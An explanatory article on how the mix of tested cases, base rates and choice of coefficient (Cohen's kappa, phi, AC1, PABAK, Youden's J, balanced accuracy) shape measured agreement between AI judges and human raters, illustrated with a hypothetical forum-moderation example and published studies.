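# How the choice of test cases shapes measured agreement between AI and human judges

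## What an agreement score measures, and over which cases

An AI judge is a model that gives verdicts a person would otherwise give, such as whether an answer is correct, which of two replies is better, or whether a post breaks a rule. Most AI judges are large language models, and researchers usually call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge". Developers use AI judges because human reviewers are slow and expensive. Before relying on a judge, they normally have people and the judge label the same sample of cases, then compute a score for how well the two sets of verdicts match. They treat that score as evidence about cases nobody has checked.

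An agreement score depends on the sample of cases as well as on the AI judge. The tested sample is the set of cases on which someone compared AI and human verdicts, and the target cases are the ones the AI judge will decide in use. The score measures agreement on the tested sample, and how well it predicts agreement on the target cases depends on how the two sets differ.

### The two-by-two table

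Suppose a forum wants an AI judge to mark posts as harmful or harmless. Moderators label 100 posts, and the judge labels the same 100. The forum is invented, but the counts come from a worked example in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026).

| | AI judge: harmful | AI judge: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderators: harmful | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Moderators: harmless | 20 | 30 | 50 |
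| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

By convention "harmful", the thing the forum is looking for, is the positive label. Four quantities come straight from the table:

- Raw agreement, which many papers call accuracy, is the share of cases on which the two verdicts match: (40 + 30) / 100 = 0.70.
- The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of cases that people put in the positive category: 50 / 100 = 0.50.
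- Sensitivity is the share of human-positive cases that the AI judge also calls positive: 40 / 50 = 0.80.
- Specificity is the share of human-negative cases that the AI judge also calls negative: 30 / 50 = 0.60.

These scores take the moderators' verdicts as the standard, although moderators disagree among themselves. The table also has no cell for cases where the judge declines to answer. Researchers who drop these cases get a different score from those who count them as "harmless".

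### Agreement beyond chance

A judge can reach high raw agreement by giving every case the same label. Bland's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a section of a medical statistics textbook, gives an example that fits the forum well. Suppose the moderators find 20 of 100 posts harmful. One judge marks every post harmless and so agrees with them on 80. Another agrees with them on 10 of the harmful posts and 70 of the harmless ones. Both judges have 80% raw agreement, though only the second has any ability to tell harmful posts from harmless ones.

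Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, separates them by subtracting the agreement that two unrelated raters would reach given how often each uses each label:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the forum's original table, the moderators call 50% of posts harmful and the AI judge calls 60% harmful. If their verdicts were independent, they would both call 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30 of the posts harmful and 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20 harmless. Chance agreement is therefore 0.50. Observed agreement is 0.70, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means the raters agree less often than expected by chance. In Bland's example, the judge that never flags anything gets a kappa of 0 and the other gets 0.37.

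Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, suggest thinking about kappa in terms of disagreement. Kappa is 1 minus the ratio of actual disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The forum's judge and moderators disagree on 30% of posts, and unrelated raters with the same label rates would disagree on 50%, so kappa is 1 − 0.3/0.5 = 0.4.

Raw agreement and kappa can differ widely on the same data. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a scoping review of medical uses, collected 13 studies in which raw agreement with experts ranged from 0.66 to 0.96, with a median of 0.83. One study in the review reported raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59 on one dataset. Those figures imply a chance agreement of about 0.51. If the verdicts were yes/no, that is close to the 0.50 expected when each rater splits its verdicts evenly. The review attributes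 such gaps to one category dominating the sample, but a gap of about 20 points can occur without that.

Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but it still depends on which cases are tested. Its chance term is calculated from the label rates in the tested sample, so kappa changes when those rates change. When nearly all cases get the same label, kappa can fall close to zero while raw agreement stays high.

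### Scores that repeat one another

Validation reports often list several coefficients side by side, but for yes/no verdicts many of these have the same value and so aren't separate pieces of evidence. Rao and Callison-Burch show algebraically that Pearson's correlation, Spearman's rank correlation, Kendall's tau-b, the Matthews correlation coefficient and the phi coefficient are all equal whenever both raters use both labels at least once.

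The reasons are simple enough to follow on the forum's table. Phi is just Pearson's correlation with "harmful" coded as 1 and "harmless" as 0. Spearman's correlation replaces values by ranks before doing the same calculation, but with only two values there are only two ranks, so the replacement amounts to a change of units. Kendall's tau-b counts pairs of posts. A pair is concordant if the post that the moderators rank higher is also the one the judge ranks higher, which happens 40 × 30 = 1,200 times; the opposite happens 10 × 20 = 200 times. The difference, 1,000, is also the top line of the formula for phi:

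phi = (40 × 30 − 10 × 20) / √(50 × 50 × 60 × 40) = 1,000 / 2,449 = 0.408

Kappa has the same numerator as phi but a slightly different denominator. Both denominators are averages of two products. The first product is the number of posts the moderators call harmful times the number the judge calls harmless (50 × 40 = 2,000), and the second is the number the moderators call harmless times the number the judge calls harmful (50 × 60 = 3,000). Phi uses their geometric mean, 2,449, and kappa uses their ordinary average, 2,500. The geometric mean is always the smaller of the two unless the products are equal, which happens only when the judge and the moderators call posts harmful at the same rate. So when agreement is better than chance, kappa is lower than phi whenever the rates differ, and the gap grows with the difference.

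Kappa and phi are close in the forum's table, at 0.400 and 0.408, but they can differ much more. Suppose moderators call 40 of 100 posts harmful, and a judge flags all 40 plus 40 of the 60 harmless posts. Phi is again 0.408, but kappa drops to 0.29 because the judge flags twice as many posts as the moderators do.

Neither coefficient shows the direction of the error. A second judge could rate the forum's original 100 posts so that both it and the moderators call 30 harmful, only the moderators call 20 harmful, only the judge calls 10 harmful, and neither calls the other 40 harmful. Raw agreement would still be 0.70, kappa 0.40 and phi 0.408. Yet the first judge would take down 20 harmless posts and leave 10 harmful ones up, while the second would take down 10 harmless posts and leave 20 harmful ones up. That difference matters a great deal to a forum worried about threats. Rao and Callison-Burch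 recommend publishing the whole table, or at least sensitivity together with precision (the share of AI-flagged cases that people also flag). The best argument for doing so is that it shows which kind of error a judge makes more often.

It is less clear how common redundant reporting is. Rao and Callison-Burch surveyed 24 papers on AI judges and evaluators, and placed 11 mainly under graded scores, seven under comparisons between pairs of answers, and only three under yes/no verdicts. The papers that reported several correlations together mostly did so for graded scores, where the coefficients differ and may each be informative. More troublingly, the survey found that papers seldom explained their handling of ties, invalid outputs and refusals as a deliberate choice, though it changes the reported score.

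### Correlation is a weaker demand than agreement

When verdicts are grades instead of yes or no, an AI judge's scores can correlate perfectly with human scores without ever matching them. If moderators rate four posts for severity as 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the AI judge rates them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is 1 even though every AI rating is one point lower. Correlation measures whether the judge's scores rise and fall with the human ones, so it doesn't detect a judge that is harsher or more lenient by a constant amount.

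In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) tested 54 models for both correlation and agreement with human scores. The models and three expert annotators compared 1,994 generated answers with reference answers and scored each as wrong, partly right or right. Thirty-six models reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score. Only 27 of those also passed a second test, which compared each model's kappa with the annotators to the kappas among the annotators themselves. The other nine, a quarter of those that passed the correlation test, did not match the annotators' actual scores closely enough.

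The right demand depends on how the ratings are used. A forum that sends the worst-rated posts to a human first only needs the judge to rank posts well, but a forum that deletes everything rated 4 or above needs the judge's 4 to mean the same as the moderators' 4.

### The score as a weighted sum

Each of these scores pools all the posts in the sample. Sort the posts into types, in any way that puts every post in exactly one type, and raw agreement comes apart into pieces:

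overall raw agreement = sum over types of (share of the sample in that type × raw agreement within that type)

The number of matches in the whole sample is the sum of the matches in each type of post. Dividing these counts by the total number of posts turns them into shares.

Suppose 60 of the forum's 100 posts are plainly worded and 40 are ironic. Among the plain posts, the judge and the moderators both label 30 harmful, only the moderators label 2 harmful, only the judge labels 4 harmful, and neither labels the other 24 harmful. They therefore agree on 54 of 60, or 0.90. Among the ironic posts, the same four counts are 10, 8, 16 and 6, so they agree on 16 of 40, or 0.40. The counts for the two groups add up to the original table, and the identity gives an overall agreement of 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.70.

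Another sample could have the same judge, the same moderators and the same pattern of verdicts within each type of post, and differ only in how many posts of each type it contains.

| Plain posts | Ironic posts | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.50 | 0.02 |

The judge is the same in all of these rows. Someone who tested it on posts from a section of the forum where people write literally would find it decent, while someone who used posts from the satire board would find it useless, and both measurements would be correct. An agreement score therefore describes a judge on a particular sample, and "the agreement rate of this model" is incomplete unless the cases are specified. A type of case that is missing from the sample has a weight of zero, so the score carries no information about it, however common it is among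 the target cases.

The types can be anything, such as topics, languages or levels of difficulty. If the human verdict defines them, their shares are the base rate and its complement, and the agreement rates within them are sensitivity and specificity. With a base rate of 0.50, sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.60, the identity gives 0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.70. Vanbelle and colleagues give a related version for two raters of equal standing, in which raw agreement is a weighted average of agreement on positives and agreement on negatives. They note that the negatives dominate the total when positives are rare.

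Kappa can't be broken down as simply, because its chance term depends on the label rates of the pooled sample. Rao and Callison-Burch give the example of a rubric with an easy criterion that applies to 80% of items and has a kappa of 0.9, and a hard one that applies to 5% and has a kappa of 0.2. The average of the two is 0.55, but they put the kappa for all decisions pooled together near 0.85. Part of the increase comes from pooling itself, because the easy criterion is usually met and the hard one rarely is. A judge that has learned only this difference will agree with people far more often than the pooled chance term predicts.

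*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (2026) tested a majority vote of three models on whether chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis were safe. The vote matched the human consensus with an overall kappa of 0.74, but kappa for individual criteria ranged from 0.34, for whether the reply embellished, to 0.97, for whether it failed to make a referral. A clinic worried mainly about chatbots elaborating on delusions would learn little from the overall kappa.

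A confidence interval does not cover this problem, because it reflects only the random variation among posts from the same source. With 100 posts, the standard formula in Bland's textbook gives an interval of about 0.22 to 0.58 for the forum's kappa of 0.40. Labelling 10,000 posts would make the interval much narrower, but if the posts came from the wrong part of the forum, it would be centred on the wrong value.

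### Verbal labels for kappa

Because a kappa of 0.7 means little to most readers, papers often describe it in words. The usual scale comes from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*: below 0 is "poor", 0 to 0.20 "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and 0.81 to 1 "almost perfect". Papers on AI judges still commonly use it. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports that an AI judge of rule violations agreed with human annotators 86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71, and calls this agreement "substantial".

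Landis and Koch claimed much less for the scale than its later users have. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists had classified the records of 149 patients in Winnipeg and 69 in New Orleans by how likely multiple sclerosis was. Even in that example, the label depended on the sample. When diagnoses one step apart on the four-step scale counted as agreement, the neurologists' kappa was 0.596 on the Winnipeg patients, which is "moderate" agreement, and 0.789 on the New Orleans patients, which is "substantial". The evidence for a real difference is modest, since a direct comparison was not significant at the 5% level and the difference became significant only after Landis and Koch fitted a simpler model to the data. When only exact matches counted, both kappas were low, at 0.208 and 0.297.

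The forum example has no statistical uncertainty because its numbers are stipulated. The judge's behaviour on each type of post is fixed, but its agreement is labelled "substantial", "fair" or "slight" depending on how much irony the sample contains.

Published results for current AI judges show swings of that size. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 models on three standard test sets. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.489 on MT-Bench, where experts had chosen between pairs of chatbot replies, 0.875 on JudgeBench, whose labels mark objective correctness, and 0.879 on RewardBench, which pairs a preferred reply with a rejected one. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had 0.465, 0.283 and 0.769. The two models are nearly level on MT-Bench but far apart on JudgeBench. On the Landis and Koch scale, Opus is "moderate" on MT-Bench and "almost perfect" on the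 other two, while Llama is "moderate", "fair" and "substantial", so a model's rating on one test set is a poor guide to its ratings on the others. The choice of cases does not explain all of this variation, because the test sets also ask different questions, and JudgeBench compares the models with an answer key instead of human opinion.

Other scales have the same weakness. Bland prefers a version by the statistician Douglas Altman that replaces "substantial" with "good" and "almost perfect" with "very good", and adds that what counts as good agreement depends on what the assessment is for. Comparing the judge's kappa with the kappa between humans on the same cases is more useful than any of these labels. In *EUDAIMONIA*, pairs of human annotators labelling the same responses reached a kappa of 0.76, slightly above the judge's 0.71.

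## How base rates move kappa when the judge stays the same

The forum judge's agreement score changed with the share of ironic posts in the sample. It also changes with the share of harmful posts, and the effect on kappa can be large. Take an AI judge that flags 90% of the posts moderators call harmful and clears 90% of the posts they call harmless. Its kappa is 0.80 if half the posts in the sample are harmful but 0.14 if only 1% are, even though it makes each kind of error at the same rate in both samples.

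### Kappa as a function of the base rate

Write q1 for sensitivity, q0 for specificity and b for the base rate. As shares of all posts, the cells of the two-by-two table are then:

| | AI judge: harmful | AI judge: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Moderators: harmful | b·q1 | b(1 − q1) |
| Moderators: harmless | (1 − b)(1 − q0) | (1 − b)·q0 |

The left column adds up to the AI judge's positive rate, the share of all posts that it flags:

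m = b·q1 + (1 − b)(1 − q0)

If the judge's verdicts had nothing to do with the moderators', both would call a share b·m of the posts harmful. The actual share is b·q1. The excess over chance is b(q1 − m), which works out as b(1 − b)(q1 + q0 − 1). The share that both call harmless exceeds its chance level by the same amount, because the row and column totals are fixed. Observed agreement therefore beats chance agreement by twice that amount. The denominator of kappa, 1 minus chance agreement, is the rate at which unrelated raters would disagree: b(1 − m) + m(1 − b). So:

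kappa = 2b(1 − b)(q1 + q0 − 1) / [b(1 − m) + m(1 − b)]

For the judge with sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, the formula gives:

| Base rate | Raw agreement | Posts the judge flags | Flags that moderators share | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 50% | 90% | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.90 | 26% | 69% | 0.72 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 18% | 50% | 0.59 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 14% | 32% | 0.43 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 10.8% | 8% | 0.14 |

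Raw agreement stays at 0.90 only because the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal. The forum's original judge had a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.60. When the base rate drops from 50% to 10%, that judge's raw agreement falls from 0.70 to 0.62 and its kappa from 0.40 to 0.16.

In the bottom row, 100 of every 10,000 posts are harmful, and the judge flags 90 of them. It also flags a tenth of the 9,900 harmless posts, which adds 990 false flags. A moderator who reviewed all 1,080 flagged posts would find one harmful post in every twelve.

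When positives are rare, false flags account for most of the loss in kappa, so kappa depends far more on specificity than on sensitivity. At a 1% base rate, raising the judge's sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.99 moves kappa from 0.14 to 0.15, while raising its specificity by the same amount moves kappa to 0.62. Rao and Callison-Burch give an example with a 10% base rate in which a judge finds only half of the positive cases but never flags a negative one. Its kappa is 0.64, higher than the 0.59 in the table for a judge that finds nine in ten. The judge with the lower kappa may well be better for a forum that wants to catch threats.

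Kappas from samples with different base rates are therefore not comparable. A judge with sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 has a kappa of 0.63 when 5% of the cases are positive, which is lower than the 0.70 of a judge with 0.85 on both measures when half the cases are positive. Ranking the two by kappa would put the second judge first, even though its error rate is three times as high.

### High agreement with low kappa

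The judge that marks every post harmless has even higher raw agreement when harmful posts are rarer. At a 1% base rate, it agrees with the moderators on 99% of posts, though its kappa is still 0. Its raw agreement is also higher than that of the judge that finds 90 of the 100 harmful posts.

Many researchers find it odd that 90% agreement can come with a kappa of 0.14. Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti discussed this in a 1990 article, and Rao and Callison-Burch call it the kappa paradox. As the base rate approaches 0 or 1, chance agreement approaches 1 for any judge that uses each label about as often as people do. This leaves so little room between chance and perfect agreement that a few errors can bring kappa close to 0.

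Real AI judges show this pattern too. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) had three small language models label chatbot answers to simulated mental-health patients, and compared the models with one another instead of with people. One label marked answers that suggested lab tests or a specialist, which few did. On that label, Llama3-ChatQA and OLMo 2 agreed on 97.58% of answers, with a kappa of 0.000. OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 agreed on slightly fewer, 96.24%, but had a kappa of 0.375.

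These figures are consistent with Llama never using the label, OLMo giving it to about 2.4% of answers, Qwen giving it to about 3.8%, and both giving it to 1.2%. If so, Llama was a real example of the judge that always answers no, and its 97.58% agreement with OLMo was the share of answers that OLMo also left unlabelled. On a more evenly used label, for advice to manage symptoms at home, OLMo and Qwen agreed on only 79% of answers but had a kappa of 0.48.

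A low kappa on skewed data can also arise by chance from a few cases. In *AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026), three AI judges decided whether a deliberately weak model had failed on adversarial prompts. Failures made up 90% to 97% of their verdicts. Pairs of judges agreed 80% to 87% of the time, with kappas between −0.05 and −0.11.

The paper reports 45 prompts, but its percentages fit a sample of 30. Assuming 30 prompts, one judge passed one reply and another passed three different ones. If the first judge had instead passed one of those three, the pair's kappa would have been 0.47 rather than −0.05. With so few passes, the sample provides almost no evidence about whether these judges can recognise a good reply.

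The statistical literature describes a second paradox: for the same raw agreement, kappa can be higher when raters use the labels at different rates. Suppose moderators call 70 of 100 posts harmful. One judge flags 70 posts, including 50 that the moderators call harmful. Another flags 30, all of which the moderators call harmful. Both judges agree with the moderators on 60 posts, but kappa is 0.05 for the first judge, whose flagging rate matches the moderators', and 0.31 for the second.

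The judges' errors explain the difference in kappa. The judge that flags 70 posts has a sensitivity of 0.71 and a specificity of 0.33, so it flags 71% of harmful posts and 67% of harmless ones. The judge that flags 30 posts misses more than half of the harmful ones, but every post it flags is harmful. Kappa is higher for this second judge, as one would want, since its verdicts give more information about which posts are harmful.

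### Coefficients with a different chance term

Some statisticians have tried to remove the paradox by changing how they calculate chance agreement. For yes/no verdicts, the prevalence-adjusted, bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) sets chance agreement at 0.5, however often the raters use each label. PABAK therefore equals 2 × raw agreement − 1, which is also the value of ordinary kappa when both raters split their verdicts evenly. Because PABAK only rescales raw agreement, it adds no information.

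The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a subtler replacement, AC1, in the early 2000s and set out its justification in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008). Gwet's model assumes that raters are certain about some cases and flip a fair coin on the rest. Agreement counts as chance only if at least one rater flipped a coin, and two verdicts then match half the time. The share of coin-flip cases is unknown, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly the raters use the two labels. With p for the average of the two raters' positive rates, the estimate is 4p(1 − p), and the chance term is half of that:

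AC1 = (raw agreement − 2p(1 − p)) / (1 − 2p(1 − p))

*High Agreement and High Prevalence* presents AC1 as an alternative to kappa. It reports Gwet's diagnosis that the paradox of high agreement but low kappa comes from an inadequate formula for expected agreement. AC1's chance term never exceeds 0.5.

The choice of chance term matters even when the data are not extremely skewed. *The meaning of kappa* (Guggenmoos-Holzmann, 1996) gives the example of a clinician who read the same 100 ultrasound scans twice, calling 20 positive in one reading and 18 in the other. The two readings matched on 88 scans. Guggenmoos-Holzmann notes that researchers customarily assume random readings would keep the observed totals, which makes chance agreement 0.69 and kappa 0.61. Fixing chance agreement at 0.5 gives 0.76 instead, and Gwet's formula gives 0.83. The three values differ only because each calculation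 makes a different assumption about guessing.

Supporters of AC1 argue that it matches what clinicians expect. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (2013), which Gwet co-wrote, compares the coefficients on diagnoses of personality disorders. For schizoid personality disorder, four pairs of raters agreed on 88% to 100% of patients. Their kappas were 0.565, 0.600, 0.737 and 1.000, and their AC1 values were 0.757, 0.840, 0.820 and 1.000. The paper argues that since raw agreement was high, one might expect reliability to be high too. This argument is circular, because coefficients correct for chance precisely because raters can agree often without any skill. A coefficient therefore isn't better just because it stays close to raw agreement.

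Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object to AC1's formula. It corrects for chance with 2p(1 − p), which is the rate at which two unrelated raters would disagree if both called a share p of cases positive. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. As labels become more skewed, expected disagreement shrinks, so AC1 rises where kappa falls. For the judge with sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, AC1 rises from 0.80 at a base rate of 50% to 0.87 at 10% and 0.89 at 1%.

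In an extreme example from the same paper, two raters each call 90% of cases positive and never call the same case negative. They disagree on 20% of cases, the most possible at those label rates. Kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76, which would count as "substantial" agreement on the Landis and Koch scale.

The judge that always says "harmless" is a good test of all these coefficients because it should score low on any measure of skill. The table below compares it with the 0.9 judge at a base rate of 1%. The last two rows show measures calculated directly from sensitivity and specificity.

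| Measure | Judge with sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 | Judge that always says "harmless" |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| PABAK | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| AC1 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Kappa | 0.14 | 0 |
| Youden's J (q1 + q0 − 1) | 0.80 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy ((q1 + q0) / 2) | 0.90 | 0.50 |

PABAK and AC1 give the useless judge a high score and rank it above the useful one, which makes them unsuitable for choosing an AI judge to find rare cases. Vach and Gerke leave open whether AC1 has a separate role, if it is given its own verbal scale. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* still suggests AC1 for skewed data, but warns against describing its values in Landis and Koch's terms.

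### The argument that kappa should depend on the population

Kappa's defenders accept that it falls with the base rate but don't consider this a defect. They argue from the definition of reliability in psychological testing, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences among the things tested. By this definition, a bathroom scale accurate to within a kilogram is reliable for adults but much less reliable for newborns, because newborns' weights vary less, even though the scale's errors are no larger.

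*Estimating rater agreement in 2x2 tables* shows that Cohen's kappa and three related coefficients can be interpreted both as chance-corrected agreement and as intraclass correlations, the standard measure of that share of variation. The four coefficients are equivalent in large samples under a model that Helena Kraemer published in 1979.

Suppose two raters each have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 against the true status of a post, and their errors are independent. Each rater then flags a harmful post with probability 0.9 and a harmless one with probability 0.1. Kappa between them is the share of the variance in a rater's verdicts that comes from real differences among posts. That share is b(1 − b) × 0.8² divided by m(1 − m), where b is the base rate of harmful posts and m is the proportion of posts a rater flags. Kappa is 0.64 at a base rate of 50%, 0.39 at 10% and 0.07 at 1%. At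 1%, most flags are false alarms, and the two raters' false alarms mostly fall on different posts.

These values are lower than those in the earlier table because both raters make mistakes here, whereas that table treated the moderators' labels as correct. If moderators make mistakes, the kappa between two of them also drops when positives are rare. An AI judge's kappa of 0.4 might therefore be close to a second moderator's on one sample and far below it on another.

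A measure that falls with the base rate can also be useful in practice. *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* considers epidemiologists who use an error-prone yes/no classification to measure an association, such as one between an exposure and a disease. Misclassification unrelated to the outcome pulls the odds ratio, a measure of the association's strength, towards "no effect". The paper discusses kappa's strong dependence on true prevalence and finds that, under certain circumstances, kappa indicates the size of this distortion. If only 8% of flagged posts are harmful, the flagged group is much like the unflagged group, so comparing the two will show little difference even if harmful posts differ sharply from harmless ones.

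The defence succeeds, but it treats kappa as a property of a judge and a population together, which limits what a developer can learn from it. Vach and Gerke say that any reasonable measure must depend on both the agreement rate and the prevalence. A developer who gets a kappa of 0.80 on a sample where half the posts are harmful has measured the judge's reliability for a forum with that same proportion of harmful posts, which may not exist.

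### Youden's J and balanced accuracy

The factor q1 + q0 − 1 in the formula for kappa doesn't contain the base rate. William Youden, a statistician, proposed it in 1950 as an index for rating diagnostic tests, and it is now called Youden's J. It equals sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, so it is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless posts at the same rate. Balanced accuracy, (q1 + q0) / 2, is the same measure rescaled so that guessing gives 0.5. It equals the raw agreement the judge would have on a sample split evenly between positives and negatives.

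Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that developers should choose AI judges by this measure. They have a particular job in mind: comparing chatbots by how often each does something, such as breaking a safety rule. If a chatbot breaks the rule in a share x of its replies, the judge flags a share q1·x + (1 − q0)(1 − x). Between two chatbots the false-positive terms partly cancel, and the measured difference is J times the true one. With sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, violation rates of 10% and 5% show up as 18% and 14%, so the judge shrinks a true gap of five points to four. A judge that never flags anything reports no gap at all. (Working back from flagged shares to true rates is a separate problem, which belongs with the methods for correcting a score.)

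The choice of measure can matter a lot. In one of their examples, from a proprietary dataset, two judges labelled the same 1,000 replies, of which 8.3% were violations.

| | Violations caught | Violations missed | False flags | Raw agreement | Kappa | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 63 | 20 | 133 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Judge B | 47 | 36 | 69 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.49 |

Collot and colleagues call A the better judge, but B has higher raw agreement, and the kappa calculated from their counts is also higher for B. B misses 16 more violations than A but raises 64 fewer false alarms. Which judge is better depends on what happens to a reply after it is flagged.

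The researchers also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges, where the best judge was the one that best ranked five chatbots by their true violation rates. Choosing by balanced accuracy picked the best judge 75.2% of the time, compared with 70.7% for macro-F1 (an average of two scores that combine precision and sensitivity), 67.5% for raw agreement and 61.7% for ordinary F1. Balanced accuracy's advantage over raw agreement grew as violations became rarer in the labelled sample.

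The simulation is decent evidence against using raw agreement, but weaker evidence for choosing balanced accuracy over kappa or phi, since it didn't test kappa or phi. The simulated judges were also an odd group, because about half of them were worse than guessing. Their sensitivity and false-positive rate were each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1.

J also leaves out random noise. In another example from the paper, 20% of replies are violations. One judge has a sensitivity of 0.25 and a specificity of 0.975, and another has 0.20 and 1.00. J is 0.225 for the first and 0.20 for the second, so Collot and colleagues prefer the first. But the first judge flags 7% of replies and the second flags 4%, so the share flagged by the first varies more from sample to sample. The standard deviation of a single yes/no verdict is √(m(1 − m)), where m is the share of replies flagged. It is 0.255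 for the first judge and 0.196 for the second. Dividing J by the standard deviation gives 0.88 and 1.02. With equal numbers of replies, the second judge is therefore slightly better at telling apart two chatbots whose violation rates are near 20%, despite its lower J. On any one sample, this ratio ranks judges in the same order as phi.

The main advantage of J and balanced accuracy is that they don't change with the base rate, but for the same reason they don't show what share of flags are false. J is 0.80 for the 0.9 judge whether 90% of its flags are right or 8% are, a difference that matters to a forum that automatically deletes flagged posts. Publishing sensitivity, specificity and the base rate of the tested sample is safer, because readers can use those three numbers to calculate every coefficient in this section, either for the tested sample or for their own base rate.

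This calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the base rate changes, but in practice they often do not. On a forum with few harmful posts, most of those posts may be borderline, and a judge is more likely to miss them. Collot and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that an AI judge may be more lenient towards replies from its own model family. Its error rates would then differ from one chatbot to the next, and no choice of coefficient would fix the comparison.

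### How pooling criteria inflates kappa

In a rubric, each criterion has its own base rate, so pooling all the verdicts into one table can produce a high kappa even for a judge with no skill.

Suppose a rubric for chatbot replies has two criteria. People find that 90% of replies are polite and that 10% contain a factual error. An AI judge ignores the replies and says "yes" at random, 90% of the time for politeness and 10% of the time for errors. For 100 replies, the expected counts are:

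| | Both yes | Only people yes | Only AI yes | Both no | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Contains an error | 1 | 9 | 9 | 81 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Pooled | 82 | 18 | 18 | 82 | 0.82 | 0.64 |

Raw agreement is 0.82 in every row. But in the pooled table, people and the AI judge each answer "yes" half the time, so chance agreement falls from 0.82 to 0.50 and kappa rises from 0 to 0.64, which counts as "substantial". The judge's answers reflect only which criterion usually applies, but the pooled kappa makes it look as if the judge can tell which individual replies meet a criterion.

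Switching to another coefficient doesn't remove the apparent skill in the pooled table. Sensitivity and specificity are both 0.82, so J is 0.64 and balanced accuracy is 0.82, and PABAK and AC1 are also 0.64. The skill disappears only when one calculates the coefficients for each criterion separately.

If a judge assigns labels at random but matches the base rate of each criterion, its expected pooled kappa is the variance of the base rates across criteria divided by b(1 − b), where b is the overall base rate. With two equally common criteria, base rates of 70% and 30% produce a kappa of 0.16, 80% and 20% produce 0.36, and 95% and 5% produce 0.81, which counts as "almost perfect". Researchers could easily publish this baseline alongside the pooled kappa, and readers need it to interpret the result, since a kappa of 0.70 is respectable if the baseline is 0.05 but close to meaningless if the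 baseline is 0.65.

In the psychosis study, *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury*, the three-model vote had a kappa of 0.74 when pooled across criteria, but its kappa on individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 0.97. The researchers adapted 16 messages from published clinical case descriptions and collected replies from four chatbots, for a total of 64 replies. Two people and the AI judges checked each reply against seven criteria, so each rater gave 448 verdicts.

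In the pooled results, the best single judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, was almost as good as another person. It had a kappa of 0.75 with the human consensus, and the two people had a kappa of 0.80 with each other before they settled their differences. But pooling the results obscures the low kappa on whether a reply embellished the user's delusion. The researchers suggest that this criterion is hard to pin down because it is relatively abstract, while a missing referral to professional help is easy to spot.

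The spread does not prove that pooling inflated the 0.74, because an overall kappa can lie between the criterion kappas without any inflation. Checking for inflation would require the base rate of each criterion. The researchers chose kappa over F1 because they say it handles imbalanced classes well. Kappa gives no credit for always choosing the common label, but its value still shifts with the imbalance, so part of the range from 0.34 to 0.97 could reflect how often each criterion applied. The researchers also caution that the kappas for individual criteria may change with more data, since each is based on only 64 replies.

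For rubrics with more than a few criteria, Rao and Callison-Burch recommend reporting the pooled kappa, the average of the criterion kappas, and a kappa for the final verdict on each item, such as whether a reply passes the whole rubric. If a criterion gets the same label on every case, they advise giving its counts and marking its kappa as unavailable. Dropping the criterion without comment would hide that the sample never tested it. They add that a mistake about one reply often affects several criteria at once, so 448 verdicts on 64 replies contain less evidence than 448 independent ones. To get an accurate margin of error, researchers should resample whole replies instead of single verdicts.

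## How the mix of easy and hard cases sets the score

A sample can have the right base rate and still give a misleading score, because its cases may be easier or harder than the ones the AI judge will decide in use. Suppose the forum sorts its posts into easy and hard ones, and half of each group is harmful. The judge matches the moderators on 97% of easy posts and 65% of hard ones, and within each group it misses harmful posts as often as it flags harmless ones. As with the plain and ironic posts, its score depends on the mix:

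| Easy posts | Hard posts | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.71 | 0.43 |

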